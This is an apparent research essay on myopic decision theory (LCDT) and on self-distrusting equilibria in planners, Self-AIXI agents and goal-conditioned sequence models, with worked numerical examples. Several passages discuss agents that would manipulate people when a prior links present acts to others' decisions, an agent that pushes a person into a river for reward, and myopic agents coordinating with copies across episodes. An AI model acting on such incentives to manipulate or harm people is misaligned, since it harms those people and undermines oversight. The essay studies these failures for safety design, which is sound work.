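The two contractors are actually equally bad value for this plan, since a sensible later self would never hire either one for an empty site. The flat fee misleads the planner because starting would increase its later self's spending only by changing that self's decision, which is the kind of effect LCDT ignores. Joe Collman objects more generally that an LCDT planner will accept an arbitrarily bad outcome along paths that run through agents in exchange for a tiny gain along paths that don't. He also noticed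 that the planner's verdict can depend on how one draws the graph. In his example of a planner that deletes itself to free up disk space, deletion looks useful if an arrow runs directly from the act to the available space, but useless if the arrow goes through a node for the future self's memory use that the planner treats as part of an agent.

The error grows with the number of steps. With V = 100 and c = 1, completing a plan of 150 steps loses 50. If later selves take their steps regardless of what is already in place, a planner with q = 0.98 still values the first step at 100 × 0.98¹⁴⁹, or about 4.9, and takes it because that exceeds c. Each later self has fewer steps left and so values its own step more highly, which means the plan runs to the end despite the loss.

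If a later self pays only when the earlier steps are in place, the costs count and the condition becomes

qⁿ⁻¹ × V > c × (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹).

This raises the threshold from about 0.60 to about 0.68 for the ten-step plan, and from 0.91 to about 0.975 for the fifty-step plan. For the hundred-step plan, which costs exactly as much as it brings in, no value of q makes starting better than waiting. This last result is the sensible one, but the planner reaches it only because the graph happens to connect the later costs to the state of the work.

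### What the prior may take into account

All of these calculations take q as given. In a reply to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Koen Holtman pointed out that the proposal doesn't specify whether the prior may depend on events before the decision. He sees this as a setting for designers to adjust. His *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes agents that find the best action in a deliberately altered model of the world and then perform it in the real one. He considers LCDT a design of this type and expects it to be hugely impaired at multi-step plans, to a degree that depends partly on the prior.

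If the prior does not depend on events, q is constant and the results above hold unchanged. In particular, a plan whose first step passes the test will never stall, because each later step has a lower threshold and the same q.

That is no longer true if the prior can depend on earlier events. The general condition still applies to each decision, but q can change between decisions. Suppose a planner begins the ten-step plan with q = 0.7, has a bad week, and revises q to 0.5. The second step needs q above about 0.56, so the planner stops, having spent 1 for nothing. Earlier events can also raise q. A prior might give q = 0 for an empty site and q = 0.9 for a site with foundations. A planner with this prior never lays foundations, but it will build on any it finds.

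Farquhar and colleagues make this choice explicitly for the "delicate" parts of the world that their method puts off limits. They list three ways to fill in such a part: simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy, apply a rule for how that part usually changes, or freeze it at its current value. All three can use the state of the world just before the act.

In one experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent that treats the person's position as fixed sees no benefit in pushing and takes the long path. The researchers then gave this second agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. At its next decision, it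 treated the person's new position as fixed and took the short path. The planner that builds only on foundations it finds behaves the same way.

A more permissive prior could use everything that happens before the later decision, including the results of the present act. With q = 1 for a half-built factory and q = 0 for an empty site, this is the responsive policy that made starting worth the full 9 in the previous section. A planner with this prior also avoids the mistake with the flat-fee contractor, because it expects to pay the fee only if it starts. But the prior restores the link between the present act and the later decision, which LCDT was supposed to remove. The planner now has a reason to leave its later self a reminder, and if it predicted other people's decisions in the same way, it would have a reason to manipulate them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that the filled-in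 value not depend on the act, even indirectly.

A prior can safely make the later self's decision depend on events between the two decisions that the planner doesn't control. Suppose the price of paperclips next week is equally likely to be high or low, and a finished factory will be worth 18 if the price is high and 2 if it is low. Starting costs 6, and the later self finishes with probability 0.5. If finishing is independent of the price under the prior, starting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1, and the planner waits. If the later self instead finishes exactly when the price is high, the overall probability of finishing is still 0.5, but starting is worth 0.5 × 18 − 6 = 3, so the planner starts.

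Holtman suggested building such a prior by replacing each later decision with a new node that predicts the action from earlier events. Under Farquhar and colleagues' requirement, that node could take the paperclip price as an input, but not the state of the building site.

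## When an expectation about later actions confirms itself

A designer can set q to any value, but the later self's behaviour may not match it. To study when they match, we can treat the planner and its later selves as separate players in a game who share one prior, and ask which priors their behaviour would confirm.

In the factory example, starting costs 1 and a finished factory is worth 10. Suppose the flat-fee contractor now charges 3. The fee still cancels out of an LCDT planner's comparison, so the planner starts whenever q is above 0.1.

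### What happens to each prior

At q = 0.9, starting looks better than waiting by 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8, so the planner starts. A week later, its later self can spend 3 to gain 10, so it finishes, and the project makes 6 overall. This result supports the prior, but 0.9 is too low. The later self would finish every time the situation came up, so the accurate value is q = 1. The error is harmless because every q above 0.1 leads to the same behaviour.

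At q = 0.05, starting looks worse than waiting by 0.5, so the planner waits. The later self finds an empty site and has no reason to hire a contractor, because there is nothing to finish. The planner misses out on 6 each time but never sees anything that contradicts its prior. Because LCDT uses the same q for an empty site as for a half-built factory, the fact that nobody ever hires a contractor for the empty site may even seem to support the prior.

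Both priors are therefore stable, although the planner would do much better with q = 0.9.

If the flat fee rises to 12, the planner still starts at q = 0.5, because the fee cancels out again. But the later self won't pay 12 for a factory worth 10, so it abandons the factory, and the planner has lost 1. One abandoned factory isn't very surprising at q = 0.5, but the planner would give seven in a row a probability of less than 1%, and by then it would have lost 7.

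With the higher fee, a planner with q = 0.05 is roughly right about its later self. It leaves the site empty, as it did when the fee was 3 and it was badly wrong. Someone who saw only the empty site couldn't tell whether the planner had misjudged itself.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

In game theory, an equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player wants to change their own choice. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) defined a version for players who learn about each other only from what happens. Each player does what is best given their beliefs, which must be correct about the situations that arise but can be wrong about those that don't.

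Here q is the probability the planner assigns to its later self finishing a half-built factory. At a fee of 3, two kinds of prior meet this definition. If q = 1, the planner starts the factory and its later self finishes it, as expected. If q is below 0.1, the planner never starts, so its belief is never tested. At a fee of 12, no q above 0.1 meets the definition, because the planner starts and its later self then abandons the factory.

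So in this example, excessive confidence leads to evidence that corrects it, while excessive distrust doesn't. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) finds the same asymmetry in economic policy. In one example, a ruler takes one unit of a peasant's four-unit harvest in peacetime and all four in war. War is as likely as peace, so the peasant expects to keep 1.5 units on average and plants the seed corn, since eating it is worth only 1 unit. An adviser notices that high taxes bring in four units and low taxes only one, and recommends high taxes every year. The peasant then eats the seed corn, revenue falls to zero, and the ruler discovers the mistake.

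In the other example, two countries grant monopolies to attract a foreign investor. Occasionally one refuses, and the investor puts everything into the other country. Anyone judging from the records would therefore think that refusing a monopoly brings a country no benefit, while granting one brings a combined benefit to country and investor of 3.3 on average. If both countries refused at once, the investor would still invest in both, and the benefit per country would be 4. But nobody relying on the records has a reason to try this, so the false belief that refusing brings no benefit can last indefinitely.

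Fudenberg and Levine assume that players revise their beliefs when evidence contradicts them, but a designer can fix a prior permanently. If q is fixed at 0.5, the planner facing a fee of 12 will start a factory at every opportunity and lose 1 each time. Contrary evidence removes a false prior only if something in the system responds to it, and even agents that learn the prior from their own behaviour can get stuck with a pessimistic one.

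A designer could also build in the pessimism. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes a variant called Nash LCDT, in which the planner assumes that every agent it might have influenced will make the choice that is worst for it. If the contractor charges only for work done, the planner loses 1 in the worst case if it starts and 0 if it waits, so it never starts. Shimi and Hubinger rejected the variant, partly because "paranoid people are rarely that productive in the real world".

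### Subgame perfection

A stricter test depends on what the later self would do with a half-built factory, even if the planner never starts one. Game theorists call the part of a game that remains from some point onwards a subgame. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' choices would still be an equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach. In a game like this one, we can find a subgame perfect equilibrium by working backwards from the later self's choice. At a fee of 3, the later self would gain 7 by finishing a half-built factory, so the planner should expect it to finish and should start building. At a fee of 12, the later self would abandon the factory, so the planner should wait.

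The pessimistic prior q = 0.05 is thus self-confirming at a fee of 3, but it isn't compatible with subgame perfection.

Nash equilibrium is stricter than self-confirming equilibrium but doesn't rule out the empty site either. It requires each player's strategy to be a best response to the others' actual strategies, where a strategy covers every situation that could arise. Suppose the later self's strategy is to abandon any half-built factory. Waiting is then the planner's best response, and the later self loses nothing by having this strategy because it never has to carry it out. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) discusses a game with the same structure, in which one player can keep another from acting by "threatening" a response that would hurt them both. The threat isn't credible if the other player knows the threatener's payoffs.

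They therefore add a requirement to self-confirming equilibrium. Each player must expect the others to act in their own interests, as far as the player knows those interests, unless the others have already done something unexpected. This is easy to apply to successive selves with the same goal. The planner knows that a finished factory is worth as much to its later self as to itself, so it can work out that q = 0.05 is wrong without ever starting a factory.

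However, an LCDT planner may be unable to use this conclusion. If it follows the cutting rule literally, a prior of 0.05 that it will start keeps it waiting even when it knows that its later self would finish, and its waiting then agrees with that prior. The planner has no false belief about how its later self would respond, but it is still stuck because its pessimism is now about its present decision.

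The trap exists only because the planner treats its later decision as somebody else's. A single player who controlled both decisions would compare whole plans, see that starting and finishing brings 6, and do both.

### Distrust in longer plans

In the two-step factory, the pessimistic planner is mistaken about its later self. In a longer plan it may be partly right, because later selves that share its distrust may stop.

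In the earlier ten-step plan, a planner with q = 0.5 doesn't begin, although it would continue if somebody else completed the first three steps. Suppose it takes the first step by accident. The second self has eight steps left after its own, so it values its step at 100 × 0.5⁸, or about 0.4, which is less than the 1 it would give up by taking the step. It stops, and the failure looks like good evidence that the planner was right to expect little of itself. The third self would stop too, because it would value its step at about 0.8. The planner would therefore need to take three accidental steps in a row to discover that it can finish. If each has an independent chance of 1%, that happens once in a million tries.

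Fudenberg and Levine report that patient players will experiment enough to correct false beliefs about what happens one step away from their usual course. But false beliefs about what happens two or more steps away can persist no matter how patient the players are.

Working backwards gives a different answer from q = 0.5. The tenth self would give up 1 to gain 100, so it would finish. The ninth can count on that, the eighth can count on the ninth, and so on back to the first, which can expect a net gain of 90 from the whole plan. The third self's refusal fails this test because the fourth self would have continued.

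### People who distrust their later selves

People can get into a similar position. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes Dean, who thinks of himself as hard-working and regularly stays up late. An early night would let him work better tomorrow, but he doesn't believe he would work hard even if rested. Going to bed early is like starting the factory, since both mean giving something up now for a benefit that depends on what a later self does. Dean keeps working late, so he never finds out what he would do after a good night's sleep.

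The post also gives a formal model of successive selves who keep to a poor routine because they expect their successors to punish any departure from it. In a simpler example, each day's self can choose a routine worth 1, a better activity worth 2, or nothing, and gives each following day 90% of the weight of the day before. If every self keeps to the routine, the weighted total is 10. If today's self chooses the better activity and all later selves respond by doing nothing, the total is 2. Today's self therefore keeps to the routine, and it may be right about how its successors would respond.

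This arrangement is a Nash equilibrium but isn't subgame perfect. If one self departs from the routine, the next self would gain 2 by choosing the better activity, whatever its successors did, so it has no reason to carry out the punishment. The post argues that subgame perfection is too strict for real agents, because people sometimes punish when it no longer benefits them. That seems right for people, but an LCDT planner would still choose the better activity and gain 2, because it assumes that today's choice can't provoke its later selves into punishing it.

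Expectations that depend on today's choice can also help a person. The psychiatrist George Ainslie, in *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (2005), explains willpower as a kind of bargaining between a person's present and future selves. In his account, people treat a current choice as a test case for similar choices later. Someone who resists a temptation today has better grounds to expect to resist it tomorrow, which makes resisting today more worthwhile. A lapse has the opposite effect.

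Suppose a woman can have a reward of 6 today or 10 tomorrow, and she divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days she has to wait. The 10 is worth only 5 to her today, so she takes the 6. A day earlier she would have preferred to wait for the 10, because it was then worth about 3.3 to her and the 6 was worth 3. Her rule is a form of hyperbolic discounting, under which preferences can reverse as a reward gets close.

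Now suppose she faces the same choice on four days in a row and sees today's as a test case for the rest. Giving in every day is worth 6 + 3 + 2 + 1.5 = 12.5 to her now. Holding out every day is worth 5 + 3.3 + 2.5 + 2, or about 12.8, so she holds out.

Her confidence wouldn't be enough without the link between the choices. If she were certain that she would hold out on the other three days whatever she did today, or certain that she would give in, today's choice wouldn't change the later rewards, so she would take the 6. LCDT's fixed prior puts a planner in this position. The prior can support the factory because the two steps are worthless without each other, but it can't produce willpower of Ainslie's kind, where the rewards add up.

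### Memory, promises and commitment

In *Learning Self-Control*, Ali (2011) studies how people use their past behaviour to judge how far to trust themselves. He divides a person into a far-sighted Planner, who can restrict the available choices in advance, and a short-sighted Doer, who then chooses. The Planner doesn't know how easily the Doer gives in to temptation.

One of Ali's examples fits the decision whether to exercise. Suppose exercising brings a long-run benefit of 0.75, and the effort it takes each day is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. A Doer with perfect self-control exercises whenever the effort is below 0.75, for an average net benefit of 0.28 a day. A weaker Doer acts as if the benefit were half as large, so it exercises only when the effort is below 0.375 and averages 0.21. If the Planner forces exercise every day, the average is 0.25. So the Planner should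 force exercise only if the Doer is weak.

If the Planner overestimates a weak Doer, it leaves the Doer free, keeps seeing missed sessions, and eventually learns that the Doer is weak. But a strong Doer also skips exercise on hard days, and a run of hard days can convince the Planner that the Doer is weak. The Planner then forces exercise every day and learns nothing more about the Doer. Ali proves that this happens with positive probability and connects the result to self-confirming equilibrium. More patient Planners tolerate more lapses in order to learn, and as their patience approaches the maximum, their loss from such mistakes approaches zero.

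Dean and Ali's Planner differ from an LCDT planner because a person can do something about a later self they distrust. They can remember how they behaved last time, set an alarm, or make a promise that would be embarrassing to break, all of which work by causing the later self to choose differently. Ali begins his article with the economist Robert Strotz's remark that someone who keeps abandoning plans "may learn to distrust his future behavior, and may do something about it".

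A deposit is one such method, and in Ali's model it also keeps the Planner from getting stuck. With the numbers above, the Planner of a weak Doer pays about 0.28 in advance and gets 0.375 back if the Doer exercises. The refund makes up for the part of the benefit that the Doer ignores, so the Doer exercises on 75% of days instead of 37.5%. On average the refunds equal the deposits, and the person gets the full 0.28 a day that perfect self-control would bring. The Planner also keeps learning about the Doer, because the Doer is still free to choose.

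An LCDT planner would treat the same deposit as a bet on something it can't affect. It would pay only if it already thought it had more than a 75% chance of exercising. A planner that correctly estimated its chance at 37.5% would turn the deposit down, even though paying it would double how often it exercised.

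## Agents that learn the prior from their own behaviour

Shimi said that he didn't know where an LCDT planner's prior should come from. One natural source is the planner's own record. Suppose it begins with q = 0.5 and updates by Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. If the flat-fee contractor charges 3, the later self finishes every factory, and q rises to 2/3 after the first, 3/4 after the second, and so on towards 1. If the fee is 12, the later self abandons every factory, and q falls to 1/3, then 1/4. After eight failures, the planner has lost a total of 8, and q has reached 0.1, where it no longer has a reason to build.

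Learning doesn't help a planner that begins with q = 0.05, since it never builds. Researchers found a more general form of this problem when they designed agents that learn a self-model, which predicts the agent's own future actions, and choose each act assuming the self-model is right. They wanted to know whether such an agent eventually acts as well as one that plans its whole future.

### Self-AIXI

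The standard of comparison is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent in an unknown environment. The model is theoretical because no real computer could run it. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It updates the weights as it observes more, works out the best plan for the entire future, and takes the first action of that plan.

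*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) presents Self-AIXI, an agent with the planning removed. It still learns a model of the environment, but it also learns a model of its own policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history. This self-model is a weighted mixture of many candidate policies, and the weights shift towards those that best predicted the agent's past actions. For each available action, Self-AIXI estimates the total reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as the self-model predicts. It takes the action with the highest estimate.

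An agent that chooses between two actions at each step has more than a million possible sequences of twenty actions. AIXI has to find the best sequence, while Self-AIXI compares only the two actions it could take next. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that practical systems already partly do this, by training a model to imitate the results of a slow search and then using the model to narrow later searches. They think Self-AIXI arguably describes people too, since we plan without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

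Self-AIXI's predictions about its later actions can depend on what it does now, so it lacks LCDT's safeguard against manipulation. But like an LCDT planner, it takes a prediction of its later actions as given instead of choosing them now, so a pessimistic prediction can stop it from starting a plan.

(The present act also changes the weights in the self-model, so starting a factory can be evidence that the agent is the type to finish. Wyeth and colleagues note that one formula in the original paper leaves out this update, and that without it Self-AIXI would be a kind of causal decision theorist.)

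### Why short-sighted choices can add up to a long plan

Self-AIXI's choice is an example of policy improvement, a basic operation in reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn from rewards). Policy improvement starts with any policy and, in each situation, switches to the action that would be best if the agent followed the old policy afterwards. The new policy is at least as good as the old one in every situation.

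In the ten-step plan, each step reduces reward by 1 and completing the last step adds 100. If the self-model predicts that the agent will never take a step, the improved policy takes the tenth step when nine are already in place, because doing so gains 99 immediately. In every other situation, a step loses 1 and the self-model predicts that no more steps will follow, so the improved policy still does nothing.

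If the self-model is replaced with this improved policy and the operation is repeated, the agent can predict that it will take the tenth step, so the ninth becomes worth taking. Each further round adds one earlier step, as in working backwards from the last self. After ten rounds the agent carries out the whole plan, although it only ever compared its immediate options.

The process stops at a policy where changing a single action would not help in any situation. With discounted rewards, such a policy is optimal, because any better policy would have to differ from it somewhere, and at least one of those differences would be an improvement on its own.

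This argument requires the self-model to be accurate for every situation, including those the agent never reaches. In the example, the first improvement was in what the agent would do with nine steps already in place. An agent that learns only from its own history and has only ever faced an empty site has never observed itself in that situation.

### The original proof and its gaps

Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI and shares several of its properties, including the highest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence, which measures how well an agent performs across a very wide range of environments. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) also states that the two agents' performance converges "under suitable conditions".

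The original proof assumes that the agent is sensible "off-policy", which roughly means that its estimates stay reasonable for courses of action it doesn't follow. Catt and colleagues conjectured that this holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses, except possibly some exotic ones.

Wyeth and colleagues identified two gaps. The proof assumes that the agent's real policy is among the candidates in its self-model, but Catt and colleagues hadn't constructed any set of candidates for which this is true. Also, no one had shown that the off-policy condition holds for any combination of candidate policies and environments. Wyeth and colleagues closed only the first gap.

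### Reflective oracles

The first gap arises because Self-AIXI's behaviour depends on its self-model, which must in turn give some weight to that behaviour. Game theorists say that beliefs meeting this requirement contain a "grain of truth".

A contrary agent shows why the requirement is hard to meet. Suppose the agent asks a predictor whether it is more likely than not to play "up". If the answer is yes, it plays "down", and if the answer is no, it plays "up". Either answer is wrong, so no predictor that gives a definite answer can model this agent.

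A reflective oracle, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano devised in 2015, gets around this by answering some questions at random. Each question is whether a given program, with a given input, produces a particular output with probability above some number p. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is higher than p and no if it is lower. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer randomly with any odds.

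The contrary agent no longer causes a contradiction. Its question has p = 1/2, and the oracle answers yes half the time. The agent then plays up half the time, so the true probability is 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly. An agent can also estimate the probability of its own next action as precisely as it likes by varying p.

Wyeth and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that such oracles exist for agents with any finite number of actions. They then consider the set of policies that a program could follow with access to the oracle. This set includes every computable policy, a mixture that gives weight to every policy in the set, and a Self-AIXI agent that uses this mixture as its self-model. That agent's beliefs about itself therefore contain a grain of truth. Some reflective oracles are also "limit-computable", which means that a program can produce a series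 of guesses that approach the right values, though it can't calculate how close each guess is.

All the parties have to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for separate players in a game, but sensible for one agent that predicts itself and its environment.

A grain of truth guarantees that the agent's predictions of what it will actually do and see become accurate as its history grows. The guarantee doesn't cover predictions of what the agent would do after an act it never takes, which the off-policy condition was meant to handle.

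### An agent that never begins

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) proved in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the off-policy condition can fail. They also reported that Cole Wyeth had pointed to the same failure at about the same time, without a rigorous proof. Their counterexample covers agents that plan their next k actions and then rely on the self-model, including Self-AIXI, for which k = 1.

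In the version for k = 1, the agent plays up or down at every step, and its rewards are as follows:

- Up earns R as long as the agent has never played down.
- Down earns 1 if the previous action was also down.
- Anything else earns 0.

Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, and totals are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. If R is 0.85, playing up forever is worth 0.85. Playing down forever earns nothing on the first step and 1 on every later step, so it is worth 0.9, and the agent should play down.

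Suppose the agent understands these rules perfectly, but its self-model predicts that it will always play up, even after a down. If it plays down now, it earns 0, and it expects to go back to up afterwards, which also earns 0 because the down has broken its run of ups. So down looks worth 0 and up looks worth 0.85. In the words of Meulemans and colleagues, the agent doesn't "trust its future self". It plays up, the self-model turns out to be right, and the same thing happens at every later step.

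The agent is wrong to distrust itself. If it ever played down, it would play down again, because another down would earn 1 immediately and an up would earn 0. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, as in the example of the planner and the empty site.

For larger k, the agent has to play down k + 1 times in a row before it earns 1. Meulemans and colleagues choose R between γᵏ⁺¹ and γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor, here 0.9. Switching permanently to down is better because R is below γᵏ. But because R is also above γᵏ⁺¹, the agent rejects the switch as long as it expects to play up after k downs, even if it assumes that every reward after that up would be 1. When k = 1, these limits are 0.81 and 0.9. When k = 10, they are about 0.31 and 0.35, so an agent that plans ten steps ahead could keep earning 0.33 per step forever when it could have earned 1.

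### How a learned self-model can be so stubborn

A broad enough prior might seem to prevent this dogmatism. Self-AIXI's prior gives some weight to every policy in a very large set, and playing down even once would refute the hypothesis that the agent always plays up. When the agent imagines playing down, it should therefore shift its weight to the other policies and expect some of them to keep going.

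The proof deals with this by choosing the programming language that defines the prior. A policy's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, which depends on the language. Meulemans and colleagues construct a language in which "always up" has very short programs. Every other program has a modified version with a much shorter code, which behaves like the original until it has produced k downs in a row and then plays up forever. For the self-model to be at least 99% certain of returning to up, the modified version's code must be at least eight bits shorter than the original's, which makes it at least 256 times as likely. So even when the agent imagines a run of k downs, nearly all the weight is on policies that then return to up.

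The theorem refutes the general guarantee, because the agent never begins even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth, its model of the environment is nearly perfect, and it has unlimited data. This holds whatever oracle the agent uses, so a reflective oracle doesn't prevent the trap. The theorem doesn't show that a self-model written in an ordinary language would be as pessimistic as one written in this language, which nobody would choose by accident.

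Planning further ahead can lead the agent to play down. In the example with R = 0.85, suppose it plans its next m actions and still expects to play up forever afterwards. A run of m downs is then worth 0.9 − 0.9ᵐ, which first exceeds 0.85 when m is 29, so an agent that plans 29 steps ahead plays down. But for any fixed m there is a harder environment with a longer run of unrewarded downs. Meulemans and colleagues prove that agents whose planning horizon grows without limit eventually choose what is nearly best by their own beliefs, and the proof doesn't need the off-policy condition.

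### What random exploration adds

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) found a remedy that keeps Self-AIXI's one-step choice. At each step, the agent picks a random action with small probability τ and otherwise chooses as before. Kim and Lee prove, without assuming anything about off-policy behaviour, that this version performs close to optimally.

In the example, let τ be 0.002. Each step then has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accidental down. When one happens, the agent permanently loses the 0.85, but another down now earns 1, so it plays down deliberately. That second down contradicts every policy that predicted an immediate return to up, and the self-model starts to learn that the agent keeps playing down. The agent still occasionally plays up by accident and loses two steps of reward, so it averages about 0.998 per step.

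One accident is enough in this case because it makes the rest of the plan look attractive, as happened with the planner that found a half-built factory. For the general case, Kim and Lee need a different argument, one showing that accuracy about what the agent does leads to accuracy about what it might have done.

Suppose the agent has two actions and explores on 2% of steps. Each action then has a probability of at least 1%, whatever the agent prefers. A large error in the self-model's predictions of what follows the action "down" would therefore cause an error at least about one-hundredth as large in its predictions of the agent's actual future. If a Bayesian learner's beliefs contain a grain of truth, its errors about its actual future shrink towards zero, so its errors about what follows "down" must shrink too.

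The bound in their proof is 2β ÷ (τ/A)ᴸ, where β is the remaining error about the actual future, A is the number of actions, and L is the length of the course of action. When τ/A is 0.01 and β is one in ten thousand, the error about a single unusual action is at most 0.02. To get the same accuracy for three unusual actions in a row, β has to be one in a hundred million.

Without exploration, a course of action that the agent never follows has probability 0, and there is no longer a bound. The stubborn agent's self-model was perfectly accurate about its actual future, but that accuracy gave it no information about what would happen if it chose down.

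Kim and Lee then use the loss from each single choice to bound the agent's total shortfall from the best policy. At any point, this shortfall is no greater than the loss from the present choice plus γ times the expected shortfall one step later. Applying this repeatedly gives a bound that is a discounted sum of one-step losses. Once the self-model is accurate, these losses come almost entirely from exploration, and the total shortfall is at most about 2τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.002 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.04. The stuck agent falls short by 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05, so the bound rules out that outcome.

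By this standard, the exploring agent can do better than AIXI. Kim and Lee cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can guarantee a shortfall below a quarter in every environment.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. It applies only in the limit, and the wait could be enormous. At τ/A = 0.01, a particular series of ten exploratory actions has a probability of one in 10²⁰. The proof also compares the agent only with the best that anyone could do from its current situation. If a random action burns down the factory, the comparison starts from after the fire. An agent that explores everything will eventually try its irreversible options, and this definition of success doesn't count the loss.

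### Sequence models conditioned on success

An agent can also learn its self-model from somebody else's behaviour. Kim and Lee consider this for AIQI, a relative of Self-AIXI that predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. If AIQI learns from a history in which another policy chose the actions, it comes to prefer the actions that would be best if that policy also made the later choices. But AIQI will make those choices itself, so its preferences can be badly mistaken.

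Some practical systems, such as Decision Transformers, have the same structure. A Decision Transformer learns from recorded data to predict sequences of situations, actions and rewards. To use it as an agent, someone repeatedly has it predict the next action, given that the sequence ends in a high reward, and carries out that action. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, analyse a flaw in this method. At each step, the model favours actions that would lead to success if later choices followed the training data, but those choices will come from the model conditioned on success, which usually chooses better.

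In their example, a runner in a mountain race first chooses between a fast path over a ridge and a slow path through a forest. The ridge path forks, and one branch leads to certain success while the other ends in a chasm. The forest path also forks, but both branches give a 75% chance of success. In the training data, runners choose at random at every fork.

Half of the runners who took the ridge succeeded, compared with three-quarters of those who took the forest. A model conditioned on success therefore chooses the ridge and the forest in the ratio 0.5 to 0.75, so it takes the ridge 40% of the time. If it reaches the fork on the ridge, it never takes the branch to the chasm, because no successful runner did. So it would always succeed on the ridge, but it takes the ridge less often than the random runners did.

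The model reasons like a planner that won't start a factory because it expects its later self to be careless. Better data wouldn't help, because the model already predicts the random runners correctly, but they are the wrong people to predict.

The usual remedy is to let the model act, add its own behaviour to the training data, and condition on success again. In the race, each further round multiplies the odds of choosing the ridge by 4/3, because the ridge now always succeeds and the forest succeeds three times in four.

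| Rounds of conditioning | Probability of choosing the ridge | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random runners) | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 19 | 0.99 | 0.998 |

The overall chance of success rises in the first round because the model no longer falls into the chasm, even though it chooses the ridge less often. Later gains come from the model learning to rely on its own behaviour on the ridge.

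Karwowski and Douglas prove that the expected return never falls from one round to the next and that the policies converge. If the original data give every action some probability in every situation, they converge to an optimal policy. Karwowski and Douglas also prove that the mismatch between assumed and actual later choices disappears in the limit.

When actions have predictable effects, n rounds of retraining produce the same policy as conditioning the original model once with every chance of success raised to the nth power. In the race, the forest's 0.75 chance of success becomes 0.75ⁿ, while the successful branch of the ridge stays at 1. The ratio of ridge to forest is therefore 0.5 to 0.75ⁿ, which gives the probabilities in the table. A developer can get similar results by using more computation in training or, when the system is in use, by generating many candidate answers and picking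 the best. The equivalence fails when actions have random effects, although retraining still works.

The requirement that every action has some probability serves the same purpose here as random exploration. A Self-AIXI agent that had learned its self-model from the random runners would compare 0.5 with 0.75 and always take the forest, so it would never find out how it behaves on the ridge. The model conditioned on success also errs toward the forest, but it still takes the ridge 40% of the time, and those runs correct its expectations. If the original runners had never taken the ridge, no amount of conditioning would make the model take it.

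Developers who want to measure the mismatch face a related problem. Karwowski and Douglas define a policy's incoherence as the distance between its choices and the choices that its own future behaviour would justify, averaged over the situations it reaches. Suppose a runner always takes the forest, but would always choose the chasm if put on the ridge. The forest is the right choice given what the runner would do on the ridge, and the mistake on the ridge doesn't count because the runner never gets there. The runner's incoherence is therefore zero, even though it has only a 75% chance of success in a race that any runner could win.

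So far, the evidence that this affects large systems is indirect. Karwowski and Douglas tested their results only on toy problems. They point to experiments by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues on why deep reinforcement learning works in some environments and fails in others. It tended to work where the action that is best if random play follows is also best if optimal play follows, and to fail where the two actions differ. They differ in the mountain race. Karwowski and Douglas suggest that these learning algorithms may also be choosing as if somebody less competent will take over afterwards, but haven't yet worked out the exact connection.

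## How this differs from cooperating with copies of oneself

An LCDT planner that starts a factory makes things easier for its later self, but it does so because it wants the factory and already expects its later self to finish the job. It learns nothing from its own choice about what that self will do.

An agent can also help its other selves without sharing a goal with them. It may treat its own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose, or it may be unsure which of the selves it is. Either can lead an agent that cares only about its present reward to give up some of it. Xu and Hubinger described both as problems for myopia in *Open Problems with Myopia*, before LCDT existed.

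### The button

In one example, pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 in the present episode and takes away 10 in the next. The self in each episode cares only about that episode's reward. If every self presses, each gains 1 from its own press and loses 10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9, whereas each gets 0 if none of them press.

Suppose a self thinks its predecessor pressed with probability p. Pressing is then worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10p, so a CDT agent presses whatever p is. An LCDT agent also presses, because LCDT only cuts causal paths from the current decision to other decisions, and no such path leads to the predecessor's decision, which is in the past. No prior can change the choice, because the payoff is the sum of separate contributions from the two decisions, as in the war game.

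The self might instead reason that its predecessor faced the same rewards and thought in the same way, so whichever choice it makes, its predecessor probably made the same one. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this "superrationality". If the two choices always match, pressing yields −9 and refraining yields 0, so the self refrains. It thereby helps a successor that cannot repay it, while benefiting from the restraint of a predecessor it cannot affect.

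The match doesn't have to be perfect. Let a be the probability that the predecessor pressed if the present self presses, and b the probability that it pressed if the present self refrains. Pressing is worth 1 − 10a and refraining is worth −10b, so the self refrains when a − b is above 0.1. For example, if a = 0.60 and b = 0.45, pressing is worth −5 and refraining is worth −4.5.

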